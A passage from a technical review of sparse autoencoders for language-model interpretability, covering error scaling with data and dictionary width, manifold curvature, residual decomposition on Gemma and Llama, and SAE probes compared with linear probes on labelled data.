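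The floor also depends on sparsity. The EV ceiling of 0.760 applies only to k = 32, and Koriagin and colleagues' JumpReLU SAE, with about 100 active latents, reached 0.763. The 24 per cent of variance described as unreachable is therefore not a fixed property of Llama's activations. It is also unclear whether 32 is the right setting, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found evidence in similar models that SAEs mix features when L0 is well below 200.

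Finally, the floor combines approximation error with the part of the inference error that comes from the encoder's form. Gao and colleagues measured part of the inference error by keeping each SAE's choice of active latents and recomputing only their strengths. This noticeably lowered the error for both TopK and ReLU SAEs, so some of the error comes from the encoder. A solver that could also choose different latents might lower the error further, by an amount that cannot be measured from the grid.

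### Do the interpretability scores level off too?

Koriagin and colleagues ran SAEBench on 24 of their middle-budget SAEs, covering all eight buffer sizes for each of three widths. Sparse probing accuracy hardly changed with buffer size. Automated interpretability scores were high throughout but peaked later than EV. For the 32k dictionary, they came close to their best value at 160 million unique activations, compared with 40 million for EV, though the further improvement was modest.

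Feature absorption did not improve steadily, and for the 32k and 64k dictionaries it tended to rise as the buffer grew. This would be expected if absorption lowers the training objective, because more data would then bring the dictionary closer to an optimum that includes absorption.

Ghosh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained four SAE designs on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million activations from Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. For one ReLU SAE with 16k latents on Gemma, the share of the model's loss recovered was 0.993 with 5 million activations and 0.995 with 500 million. Its absorption score, where lower is better, was 0.041 with 5 million, 0.021 with 50 million and 0.053 with 500 million.

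The early levelling-off of loss recovered is weaker evidence than it looks, because that SAE had more than 1,200 active latents per input, which makes reconstruction easy. The metric is also lenient, because its baseline replaces the activations with zeros, which severely damages the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scores 98.2 per cent on this metric, yet replacing GPT-4's activations with that SAE's reconstructions raises the loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

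The features took much longer to stabilise. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent with one in the SAE trained on 500 million activations and counted the pair as a match if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma, 2 per cent of latents matched after training on 5 million activations, 17 per cent after 25 million and 29 per cent after 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, the figures were 28, 41 and 47 per cent.

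It is unclear how much of this is due to data. Ghosh and colleagues say that the number of optimisation steps was fixed and that each run used its activations only once. Both cannot be true, because the batch size was constant and the runs used different amounts of data. If the runs with less data took fewer steps, the comparison mixes estimation error with optimisation error, and the replay experiments suggest that optimisation error is the larger of the two.

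### Rare features

EV is an average over all activations, so a feature that seldom occurs has almost no effect on it. The chance (1 − p)^U that a feature of frequency p is missing from U independent activations is close to e^(−pU), which gives:

| Frequency of the feature | Expected occurrences in 40M | Chance of being missing | Expected occurrences in 1.28B | Chance of being missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
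| 1 in 10 million | 4 | 2% | 128 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.4 | 67% | 12.8 | 0.0003% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.04 | 96% | 1.28 | 28% |

Suppose a model has a million features that each occur once in 100 million activations, and each carries 1/32 of the variance when it occurs. Together they account for 0.0003 of the total variance, far below the tolerance of 0.005 used to choose a buffer. But the buffer of 40 million activations would miss about 670,000 of them, while 1.28 billion fresh activations would miss about three.

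Real text makes this worse, because rare topics cluster. A little-known name may appear ten times in one document and nowhere else. If a feature with a frequency of 1 in 10 million always occurs in groups of ten, its chance of being missing from the 40-million buffer rises from 2 to 67 per cent.

But a feature also needs a latent, and smaller dictionaries run out of latents sooner. Templeton and colleagues searched their SAEs for latents for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept was as likely as not to have its own latent when its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. Their largest SAE had 34 million latents, about 12 million of them in use. It had latents for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although Claude could list every borough.

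By that rule, a dictionary with 32k latents covers concepts down to a frequency of roughly 1 in 32,000. Such a concept occurs about 1,250 times in a buffer of 40 million, so dictionary size, rather than the buffer, excludes rarer ones. At the widths Koriagin and colleagues tested, more data alone would do little for very rare features. Lack of data becomes a serious limit for dictionaries with many millions of latents. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need about a billion latents in use. If each feature must occur a fixed number of times before an SAE can learn it, the data required grows in proportion to the number of features.

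To find particular rare features, researchers can instead choose text in which those features are common. If a feature is 100 times more frequent in the selected text, finding it takes a hundredth as many activations, and the feature is also more likely to get a latent. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) tested this with physics papers. An SAE fine-tuned on text retrieved for its similarity to physics had latents for more of the rare physics terms than one fine-tuned on general web text.

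Selecting training activations only for variety can worsen an SAE's reconstruction. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples in which each new activation was as far as possible from those already chosen. The varied samples gave better automated interpretability scores in 79 per cent of comparisons but worse reconstruction. They over-represented unusually large activations, so the SAE trained on a different distribution from the one it had to reconstruct.

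## The reconstruction error that remains in large dictionaries

In the training runs on Llama, about three quarters of the unexplained variance was a floor that neither more latents nor more data seemed to remove. The floor's size comes from a fitted constant, which does not identify its cause. Activations may lie on curved surfaces, which a sum of a few fixed directions reproduces poorly. They may also contain dense structure or noise that no sparse code captures. Or the encoder may pick the wrong latents, in which case part of the floor is inference error and a better encoder would lower it.

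Some researchers look for the cause of the remaining error by comparing the geometry of activations with how well SAEs reconstruct them. Others test how much of the residual x − x̂ a simple function of x can predict. Researchers often call the residual "dark matter", but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the figures published under that name measure different quantities.

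Even the fraction of variance unexplained can be misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines models in which a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, which hides their errors in other directions. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models tested, SAEs with 64 active latents failed to explain 12 to 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction. An error floor stated as a share of total variance therefore depends on whether the model has such a direction.

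### Error across the layers of Gemma

Gao and colleagues fitted their scaling law at a single layer of GPT-4. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher and colleagues fitted similar laws at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 68 in total, using the 844 JumpReLU SAEs in the public Gemma Scope collection. To limit the influence of unusually large or small activations, they divided each token's squared error by the activation's squared length and averaged over the middle 90 per cent of tokens.

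The error rises through the early layers, peaks near the middle, then dips and rises sharply at the end. At each layer they fitted

log L = a + b log n + c log k + g log n log k

where L is the error, n the number of latents and k the number active. The width exponent is then α(k) = −(b + g log k), and doubling the dictionary multiplies the error by 2^(−α). An exponent of 0.18, which is Gao and colleagues' value for GPT-4 at k = 50, means a 12 per cent reduction per doubling.

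Zaher and colleagues then tried to predict this exponent from four measures of the activations' shape, which they computed on different documents from those used to measure the error. The table gives the leave-one-out R² at k = 50. To compute it, they fitted a line to all layers but one, predicted the exponent for the layer left out, and repeated this for every layer. A value of 1 would mean perfect predictions.

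| Measure | What it captures | R², 2B | R², 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-scale curvature | How much more variance escapes a flat local fit when the neighbourhood grows from 30 to 200 points | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Tangent variation | How much the local flat fit rotates between neighbouring points | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Intrinsic dimension | How many directions a point can move in while staying among the activations | 0.82 | 0.74 |
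| Heterogeneity | How much the local dimension varies from place to place | 0.78 | 0.75 |

These numbers look better than they are because neighbouring layers resemble each other and all four measures change smoothly with depth. A stricter test held out a continuous block of a quarter of the layers at a time and dropped the layers bordering it. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together still reached an R² of 0.83 for 2B and 0.96 for 9B, while the best formula using depth alone reached 0.18 for 9B and did worse than a constant for 2B. But a flexible function of depth fits the exponents almost perfectly when it is fitted to every layer, and geometry does not predict its residuals. The Gemma measurements therefore cannot separate an effect of curvature from other things that change with depth.

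### A floor can look like slow improvement

Most Gemma layers have SAEs of only two widths (16k and 65k latents for 2B, 16k and 128k for 9B). Two widths are too few to fit a floor, so the exponents above come from a law without one, which biases them in a predictable direction.

Suppose the part of the error that width can reduce is 0.10 at 16k latents and falls with an exponent of 0.4, so that it is 0.057 at 65k latents. If there is no floor, meaning no error that width cannot reduce, the fitted exponent is 0.4. If there is also a floor of 0.10, the total error falls from 0.200 to 0.157 and the fitted exponent is only 0.17, although the reducible part shrinks just as fast.

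This seems to have happened in Gemma. Three layers of each model have SAEs of more widths than the other layers, up to seven, which is enough to fit a floor. At the three layers of 2B, the exponent fitted without a floor falls from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rises, but the exponent fitted with a floor stays between 0.38 and 0.40. So at these layers, higher curvature goes with a higher floor, but the error falls towards that floor at nearly the same rate. Zaher and colleagues conclude that curvature predicts the exponents elsewhere largely because it goes with a higher floor.

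### Why flat codes miss curved surfaces

Language models appear to represent some concepts along curves rather than single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that days of the week, ages, temperatures and colours trace smooth curved shapes in the activations of Llama-3.1 8B. Moving an activation along the shape, for example from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", changed the model's output smoothly, so the shape seems to matter to the computation. Such a shape is called a manifold, and its intrinsic dimension d is the number of directions in which one can move along it.

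Near any point, a manifold is close to its tangent plane. At a distance s from the point, it has curved away from the plane by about κs²/2, where κ is the curvature. On a circle of radius 1, the gap is about 0.005 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.02 at 0.2. The active latents of a sparse code span a flat space, so if that space covers only the tangent directions, the code misses this second-order gap.

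More active latents can cover the bend too. A d-dimensional manifold has d tangent directions and at most d(d + 1)/2 directions in which it bends, one for each pair of tangent directions (counting a direction paired with itself). A code can therefore remove the second-order gap when

k ≥ d + d(d + 1)/2

A circle needs only two latents. At the six Gemma layers with more widths, d is roughly 15 to 26, which would require 135 to 377 active latents. The fits use k = 50, well below that range.

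An appendix of *The Geometric Wall* argues that when k is too small, the gap remains even with unlimited latents. This claim seems too strong, because the gap depends on the distance s, and a wider dictionary can reduce s by giving each small patch of the manifold its own group of latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* likewise notes that curvature alone does not imply a permanent error. Zaher and colleagues leave the infinite-width limit open in their conclusion.

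A standard estimate from approximation theory shows how slowly the gap closes. If n latents spread evenly over a d-dimensional manifold, neighbouring latents are about n^(−1/d) apart. Interpolating between d + 1 neighbours then leaves a squared error proportional to

κ² · n^(−4/d)

With d = 15, halving this error takes about 13 times as many latents, and with d = 26 it takes about 90 times as many. Over the range of widths that researchers can practically train, an error that falls this slowly is hard to distinguish from one that levels off above zero. In the formula, dimension determines how fast the error falls, and curvature determines how large it is.

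### Varying dimension and curvature separately

Zaher and colleagues tested this separation on 150 synthetic manifolds in 128 dimensions. Each starts as a flat region of 4 to 16 dimensions. Thirteen stay exactly flat, and random cosine waves bend the rest by amounts chosen independently of their dimension. On each manifold, the researchers trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents at five widths, from 256 to 4,096 latents. Every training step used new points, so a limited dataset could not cause the remaining error.

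| Quantity | R² from dimension alone | R² from curvature alone | R² from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of improvement with width | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Error at the largest width | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

These figures cover the 113 curved manifolds with at least 7 dimensions. With 6 or fewer dimensions, 32 latents are enough to cover all the bending directions, so the second-order gap need not arise. The SAEs reconstructed the flat manifolds with a relative error below 0.00002.

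This is better evidence than the layer comparison that curvature plays a causal role, because depth and training budget don't affect the result. But each synthetic activation is a single point on one smooth manifold, whereas a real activation is probably a sum of many features. The experiment also measures the error at 4,096 latents, which may differ from the error that would remain with a much wider dictionary.

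### What the Gemma floors are worth

A floor is measurable at six layers, three in each of two models. Within each model, layers with higher curvature and dimension have higher floors, as expected. With so few layers, though, the order would match in both models by chance one time in 36.

The larger Gemma Scope SAEs may also have been trained on too few tokens. SAEs with up to 16k latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with 32k to 524k on 8 billion, and those with a million on 16 billion. Gao and colleagues estimate that the number of tokens needed for convergence grows as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. If 4 billion tokens were enough for 16k latents, a million latents would need about 60 billion, nearly four times as many as were used, and 128k latents would need about 15 billion, about twice as many as were used.

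Undertrained wide SAEs inflate the fitted floor, so some of that floor may be optimisation error. Zaher and colleagues discarded points where the error rose with width or the curve otherwise departed from the fitted form, and most of these points came from the two largest widths. This filter removes the clearest failures but would miss an SAE that improved less than it should have.

Every layer had the same training schedule, so the budgets do not easily explain the differences between layers. They could do so only if training converges more slowly at curved layers, which is possible. The relative heights of the floors are therefore more credible than their absolute values.

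### Spending latents on one manifold

Curvature may also cause a dictionary to miss rarer features. If extra latents keep reducing the loss on one common manifold, the dictionary may use its capacity there instead. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) works out when this would happen.

They assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy orthogonal spaces. Training then amounts to dividing N latents among the features so as to minimise

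p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on that feature with nᵢ latents. An ordinary feature with a single direction needs one latent, and any more are wasted on it. If all features are like this, the dictionary learns the N most common ones.

A manifold can use many latents. Suppose the loss on each feature falls as n^(−β) and the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)). (This α describes feature frequencies and is not the width exponent used earlier.) The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

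- If β is larger than α, the gains on common manifolds run out quickly. The number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N.
- If β is smaller than α, the number of such features grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, that second exponent is 0.7, so doubling the dictionary adds only 62 per cent more features. Even one manifold can take up most of a dictionary. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold whose reconstruction improved slowly as it received more latents, and every other feature had a single direction. Of the dictionary's 100 million latents, 97 million went to the manifold, and the dictionary found only 3 million features.

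Michaud and colleagues call this spreading of latents over a manifold "tiling". An SAE might tile a manifold because adding latents can lower the sparsity penalty. For example, four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct any point on a circle, but a point halfway between two of them needs a total activity of 1.41. A latent pointing directly at that point needs an activity of only 1. In their experiments on higher-dimensional spheres, SAEs could use more than 10,000 latents without the loss levelling off. They measured a β of about 0.05 for spheres of dimension 6 to 8.

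When the points also varied in distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead levelled off at about 2d latents, one positive and one negative for each dimension of the space. The form of the encoder may explain this. On a sphere of fixed radius, a threshold makes a latent respond only to a small region. If the radius varies, the same threshold admits a wider region for distant points, so it is harder for a one-pass encoder to keep latents local. Real features seem to vary in strength, and Michaud and colleagues regard the levelling off as the best argument that tiling is not a serious problem in practice.

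### Do real dictionaries tile?

Neither exponent is known for a language model. Michaud and colleagues found that how often latents activate in two Gemma Scope SAEs falls with rank as i^(−0.57) and i^(−0.74), and they infer an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But by their definition the slope is −(1 + α), which would make α negative and put the SAEs in the harmless regime. The slopes are weak evidence either way, because absorption and tiling change how often a latent activates.

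Many latents on one low-dimensional manifold should have nearly parallel directions. In Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of the 2B model, most latents had no near-duplicate. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97. But when Michaud and colleagues examined these latents in one SAE, all the nearest neighbours were dead. Near-duplicates were more common in an SAE trained on an image model, though some of those may be copies of the same latent.

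Bhalla and colleagues find that SAEs tile manifolds, but incompletely. They distinguish tiling from a compact solution, in which a small, fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold. On mixtures of known manifolds in 128 dimensions, an SAE with 512 latents came closest to the compact solution when about 4 latents were active per input. With fewer active latents, manifolds were split across unrelated groups of latents, and with many more, redundant latents activated for the same point. SAEs on language models showed a mixture of both solutions, dividing some parts of a manifold very finely and covering others several times.

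Real dictionaries therefore seem to waste some latents on manifolds, but there is no sign that a single manifold takes up most of a dictionary. This waste would still raise the approximation error, because latents that cover the same region as others are not available to represent anything else.

### Splitting the residual

A different approach starts with the residual itself. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, collected about 247,000 activations from text and computed the residual r = x − x̂ for each. They then used least squares to find the matrix B for which Bx comes closest to r, and tested it on activations left out of the fit. This divides the residual into two parts:

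- linear error: Bx
- nonlinear error: r − Bx

The matrix B explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance of the residual, depending on the SAE, which suggests that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces of the activations. A linear probe also predicted the squared length of the residual, typically with an R² of 0.7 to 0.95. B does more than correct for shrinkage. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10 per cent too short, but a correction for shrinkage would point along the activation x, and the predicted errors have a cosine similarity with x of only about 0.5.

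Features that the dictionary lacks should mostly count as linear error. If a missing feature's direction w is orthogonal to everything else, a matrix can read the feature's strength along w and output the same amount of w. Dense structure or noise in the activations can also count partly as linear error, because it is part of x. Encoder mistakes are different, because switching latents on and off is not a linear operation.

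Engels and colleagues next compared SAEs of increasing width with about 60 active latents, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The total error fell, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. They fitted a power law with a constant to the total and a horizontal line to the nonlinear error. The two fits divide the error into three parts, shown here with invented numbers for a total of 0.28:

| Part | How to compute it | Change with width | Invented value |
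|---|---|---|---|
| Absent features | Total minus the fitted floor | Falls | 0.06 |
| Remaining linear error | Fitted floor minus nonlinear error | Constant by construction | 0.08 |
| Nonlinear error | Variance left after adding Bx to the reconstruction | About constant | 0.14 |

Separating the error due to absent features from the remaining linear error requires extrapolating a curve, so the split has the same weakness as any fitted floor. The nonlinear error can be estimated without extrapolation, at least at the widths tested. It was roughly constant across widths at layer 12 of the 2B model but fell somewhat with width at other layers. At a given width, it was lower when more latents were active.

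The same inputs stay hard to reconstruct as dictionaries grow. Multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's errors well. For individual tokens too, the linear part of the error shrank with width while the nonlinear part barely changed.

Results from SAEs trained on narrower text support the idea that part of the linear error comes from features missing from the dictionary. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applied the same split to SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B's activations on clinical text alone. These SAEs left less error than the general Gemma Scope SAEs, and a smaller share of it was linear. The general SAEs had evidently missed linear structure that the clinical SAEs could learn.

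### Is the nonlinear part different in kind?

Engels and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear part consists mainly of errors the SAE introduces, rather than features it has yet to learn. To test this, they took an SAE with 16k latents, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error. Its latents also scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated interpretability than those from the linear error.

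The differences are in the expected direction but small. An SAE could still explain 41 per cent of the nonlinear error, so that error has plenty of structure. The comparison also uses only one original SAE.

The method for splitting the error was tested on artificial activations, with an SAE's reconstructions as inputs so that the true dictionary was known. Removing latents simulated absent features, adding noise to the inputs simulated dense structure, and adding noise to the outputs simulated errors introduced by the SAE. The estimate of introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise and only 0.14 with the input noise. On activations built from random directions, the method failed even without noise, because the total explained by the reconstruction and the linear fit varied with the number of features removed when it should have stayed constant. The split therefore depends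 on how the features are arranged, which is unknown for real activations.

Even a perfect encoder can leave nonlinear error, so nonlinear error is not the same as inference error. For example, if two orthogonal features have strengths that are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and a correct dictionary may use only one latent per input, the best code keeps the stronger feature and drops the weaker one. This code has no inference error, but which feature it drops depends on comparing their strengths, which a linear map cannot do. The best linear prediction of the residual explains only 37.5 per cent of its variance, so the other 62.5 per cent would count as nonlinear error.

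That error comes from the sparsity limit, so it is approximation error. It would disappear if two latents could be active, whereas adding a third feature direction to the dictionary would reduce it only by covering part of the space between the first two. This matches two of the observations on Gemma, that nonlinear error hardly changes with width and that it falls when more latents are active. An explanation based on the encoder would also have to account for both.

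### A stronger encoder on the same dictionary

Engels and colleagues tested the encoder directly by keeping the dictionaries of the layer 20 SAEs and recomputing the codes with gradient pursuit, a greedy solver that adds latents one at a time and adjusts their strengths. They gave each input exactly as many active latents as the original encoder had used, so gradient pursuit could not gain an advantage from denser codes.

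The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. Most of the reduction was in the linear error, perhaps because the solver corrected latents that were systematically too weak.

O'Neill and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a one-pass encoder leaves some gap when it must handle every possible sparse code, but it gives no size. On these real activations, the measured gap is small. Read as a relative reduction and applied to the Llama SAE with 32k latents and an error of about 0.316, 3 to 5 per cent would be 0.009 to 0.016 of the variance. That is about as much as the fitted law assigns to finite data and far less than the floor of 0.240. (The Llama SAE has a different design and sparsity, so the comparison indicates only scale.)

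Gradient pursuit is an approximate solver, so it gives only a lower bound on the inference error, and Engels and colleagues ran it at a single layer. Because it was applied after training, it also cannot fix a dictionary that has adapted to its one-pass encoder.

The small gain on Gemma still makes it unlikely that replacing the encoder after training would remove much of the error that remains in large dictionaries. Training with a better encoder might remove more, though the matching-pursuit SAE in SynthSAEBench shows that lower reconstruction error can come with worse features.

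### What the residual does to the model

The leftover error can damage a language model's predictions. Engels and colleagues recount that in 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 with SAE reconstructions and compared the effect with that of random errors of the same length. The reconstructions did more damage, several times more at some layers, which suggested that SAEs systematically lose information the model uses.

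Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran the test and questioned its baseline. They measured damage by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model's next-word probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. They confirmed the original finding when the comparison was with random errors equally likely to point in any direction.

But activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and a random error lies mostly in directions where they hardly vary. Suppose a model uses only 200 of 768 dimensions. A random error then has, on average, about a quarter of its squared length in the dimensions that matter, while an SAE's error may lie almost entirely within them. Lee and Heimersheim therefore tested errors pointing towards other real activations and towards random vectors with the same covariance as real ones. These errors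 generally did damage much closer to that of SAE errors. At layer 6 the covariance-matched errors were nearly as harmful as the SAE's, but results at other layers differed considerably.

The replication removes most of the reason to think that SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size. But an error that behaves like a typical mixture of real activations still disturbs the model, and the amount of disturbance depends on the error's size.

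The linear and nonlinear parts of the error seem to affect the model's predictions about equally, relative to their size. Engels and colleagues added each part back to the reconstruction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and measured how much of the lost prediction quality returned. Each part restored roughly the amount expected from its size, though the linear part may have restored slightly more.

This affects circuit analysis, in which researchers trace how latents at one layer influence latents at later layers. To keep the model's output exact, they often add the residual back as an uninterpreted "error node". If that node carries information, the explanation is incomplete. Engels and colleagues tried to explain the residual at layer 20 using SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into it: the previous layer's output and the attention and MLP outputs. Each predicted between 6 and 10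 per cent of the total residual and between 4 and 14 per cent of its nonlinear part. Latents from earlier in the model can therefore explain only a small part of an error node.

### Which error is which

The pieces fit the earlier decomposition only partly:

| Part of the remaining error | Most likely type | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | Approximation, because wider dictionaries reduce it | Some may have latents available but need more training |
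| Error from curvature | Approximation at a given width and sparsity | Shown causally only on synthetic manifolds |
| Reduction achieved by gradient pursuit | Inference | A lower bound, measured at one layer |
| Other linear error | Unassigned | Could be dense structure, noise or features learned very slowly |
| Other nonlinear error | Unassigned | Could come from the sparsity limit, a poor dictionary or a better code that the solver missed |

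The rows overlap because curvature may contribute to both linear and nonlinear error, so they cannot be added up to give the floor of 0.240 on Llama. No study has divided that floor among them.

The largest uncertainty is about what causes the nonlinear error. The way it changes with sparsity suggests approximation error, but a dictionary distorted by its encoder could produce the same pattern. Further training of a Gemma Scope dictionary with a solver in place of its encoder, at the same width and number of active latents, could distinguish the two. A large fall in nonlinear error would show that the original training had settled on a poor dictionary. If the error did not change with several different solvers, the sparsity limit would be the more likely cause, and reducing the error would require more active latents or units that represent curved features directly.

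## Probes compared with dictionaries on labelled data

Reconstruction error weights all variance in an activation equally. The property a researcher cares about, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack, may account for very little of that variance, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still lose it. With labelled examples, the researcher can measure the error on that property directly and can compare a linear probe on the raw activations with a probe on an SAE's latents. If only the probe on the raw activations detects the property, the SAE has lost or scattered information that a linear probe could have used.

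Most of the studies below measure probe performance with AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

### Four sources of probe error

Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, extended the classical split to probes on learned representations. They studied image encoders, networks that learn from unlabelled pictures to turn an image into a vector. A linear probe then predicts from the vector what the image shows. Four risks define the split:

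- R₁, the risk of the best possible encoder of a given architecture with the best linear probe
- R₂, the risk when the encoder comes from self-supervised training on unlimited images, still with the best probe
- R₃, the risk when the probe also has to learn from a finite set of labels
- R₄, the risk when the encoder has seen only a finite set of images too

The total is then

R₄ = R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) + (R₄ − R₃)

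and the four parts are approximation, usability, probe-generalisation and encoder-generalisation error. Usability error is high when the encoder keeps the information but not in a form that a linear probe can read.

Retraining encoders would be expensive, so Dubois and colleagues estimate the risks by changing which images the probe sees:

| Risk | Estimate |
|---|---|
| R₁ | Training error of a network of the same architecture that learned from labels throughout |
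| R₂ | Error of the probe on its own training images |
| R₃ | Error of a probe fitted to some of the encoder's training images and tested on the others |
| R₄ | Error on test images that are new to both the encoder and the probe |

Across 169 encoders, approximation error was negligible and encoder-generalisation error was small. Usability error used to be the largest, but it fell steadily from 2016 to 2019, and probe-generalisation error is now the largest. There can be a trade-off between these two errors. The encoder SwAV was more accurate than MSN with all the labels (76 per cent against 74) but much less accurate with three labelled images per class (37 per cent against 63).

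When we probe a finished language model, the encoder is fixed, and R₂ is the error of the best linear read-out. The estimate of R₂ relies on training error, which can be zero on a small dataset even for random labels. Held-out error on a large labelled sample gives a safer estimate.

### How many examples a comparison needs

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked in *On the data requirements of probing* how much data a researcher needs to tell whether one probing set-up is better than another. They measured the difference in accuracy in a small pilot study, then looked for a training set large enough that a generalisation bound fell below half that difference. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, they calculated that a bound of 0.05 requires about 40,000 examples.

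That figure comes from a counting error. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of possible probes. A probe has D + 1 weights of 32 bits each, and each weight can take 2³² values independently, so the number of possible probes is 2³² raised to the power D + 1. Zhu and colleagues instead give it as 2³² × (D + 1). The corrected bound requires about 73 million examples, which makes it useless for planning.

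Their simulations do not depend on the bound and are more helpful. They repeatedly drew test sets of a given size and counted how often a significance test detected the difference between two probes, aiming for at least 80 per cent of draws. Two versions of the language model BERT, one deliberately damaged, differed by about 13 points of accuracy on one task, and 256 test sentences were enough to detect this. BERT and GloVe, an older method that assigns each word a fixed vector, differed by only about 3 points on verb tense, so 1,024 test sentences were too few, though 4,096 were enough. A comparison of probes on one small dataset can therefore easily rank the worse probe first.

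### Why a dictionary might save labels

We can treat an SAE as a second encoder between the language model and the probe. It may raise usability error because its codes leave out part of the activation, but it might lower probe-generalisation error. If one latent represents "this is spam", the probe only has to find that latent, whereas a probe on raw activations has to learn a direction in thousands of dimensions from the labels alone.

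Gemma-2-9B's activations have 3,584 numbers, so the classical formula d/2n gives a linear probe trained on n labels an excess loss of 1,792/n. If 16 of an SAE's 16,384 latents carry the concept, fitting their weights adds about 8/n to the SAE probe's excess loss. Selecting them adds at most roughly the logarithm of the number of possible selections, divided by n, or 125/n. The total is 133/n, so by this rough estimate the SAE probe would need less than a thirteenth of the labels. The unlabelled text used to train the SAE would in effect have replaced labelled examples.

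The same argument suggests that an SAE probe should be less affected when one class is rare or some labels are wrong, because a smaller set of candidates gives fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the data.

### The test on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline made the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a text is spam. Most experiments use layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and the main ones gave similar results on Llama-3.1-8B.

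Each SAE probe is a logistic regression on the k latents whose average activation differs most between the two classes, with k equal to 16 or 128. The competing methods use the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

Picking the best of many SAE probes by test score would favour SAEs unfairly. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagine a practitioner who tries every available method, chooses the one with the best validation score and then uses it on the test set. They compare the results with and without SAE probes among the available methods.

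| Condition | What varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 balanced examples | Chosen on 14 of 113 tasks; average AUC slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half the labels flipped | No gain over logistic regression |
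| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with altered test text | Often worse than logistic regression |

(Validation data would be misleading under label noise and shift, so those two rows compare one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.)

The scarce-data result is the most direct evidence against the label-saving argument. One likely reason for it is that an ordinary probe needs fewer labels than the count above suggests. Regularised logistic regression does not have to estimate thousands of independent weights when the two classes differ along a few directions with high variance. More recent learning curves support this explanation. For a single kind of conversation, probes on a 27-billion-parameter model make half their total improvement within about 7 to 17 examples. A dictionary can then remove only a little estimation error, which does little to offset the information it loses. That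 loss was noticeable under standard conditions, where SAE probes improved with more latents or less sparse SAEs.

In the shift experiment, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the text into French. They also asked a language model to rank the latents by relevance and removed the ones that seemed irrelevant. This raised AUC by 0.02 and 0.05 on two tasks, far less than the shift had lowered it. Most of the latents were relevant, but they represented narrower concepts than their descriptions suggested.

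One result suggested the expected advantage. Three language models judged 1,000 sentences from a standard grammar dataset, and their majority vote found a quarter of the original labels wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, a single latent agreed with the corrected labels more often than a 128-latent probe, and the probe did better than logistic regression. A latent learned without labels cannot pick up labelling errors. But all three methods were about equally accurate over the whole set, so the latent must have done worse on the sentences whose labels were right.

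### Replies and a change of priorities

Some earlier work had favoured SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues attribute at least part of the disagreement to weak baselines. When both methods used only the last token of a text, SAE probes outperformed the baseline on 2.2 per cent of datasets. The figure rose to 19.6 per cent when only the SAE probes could use every token, then fell to 8.7 per cent after they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to.

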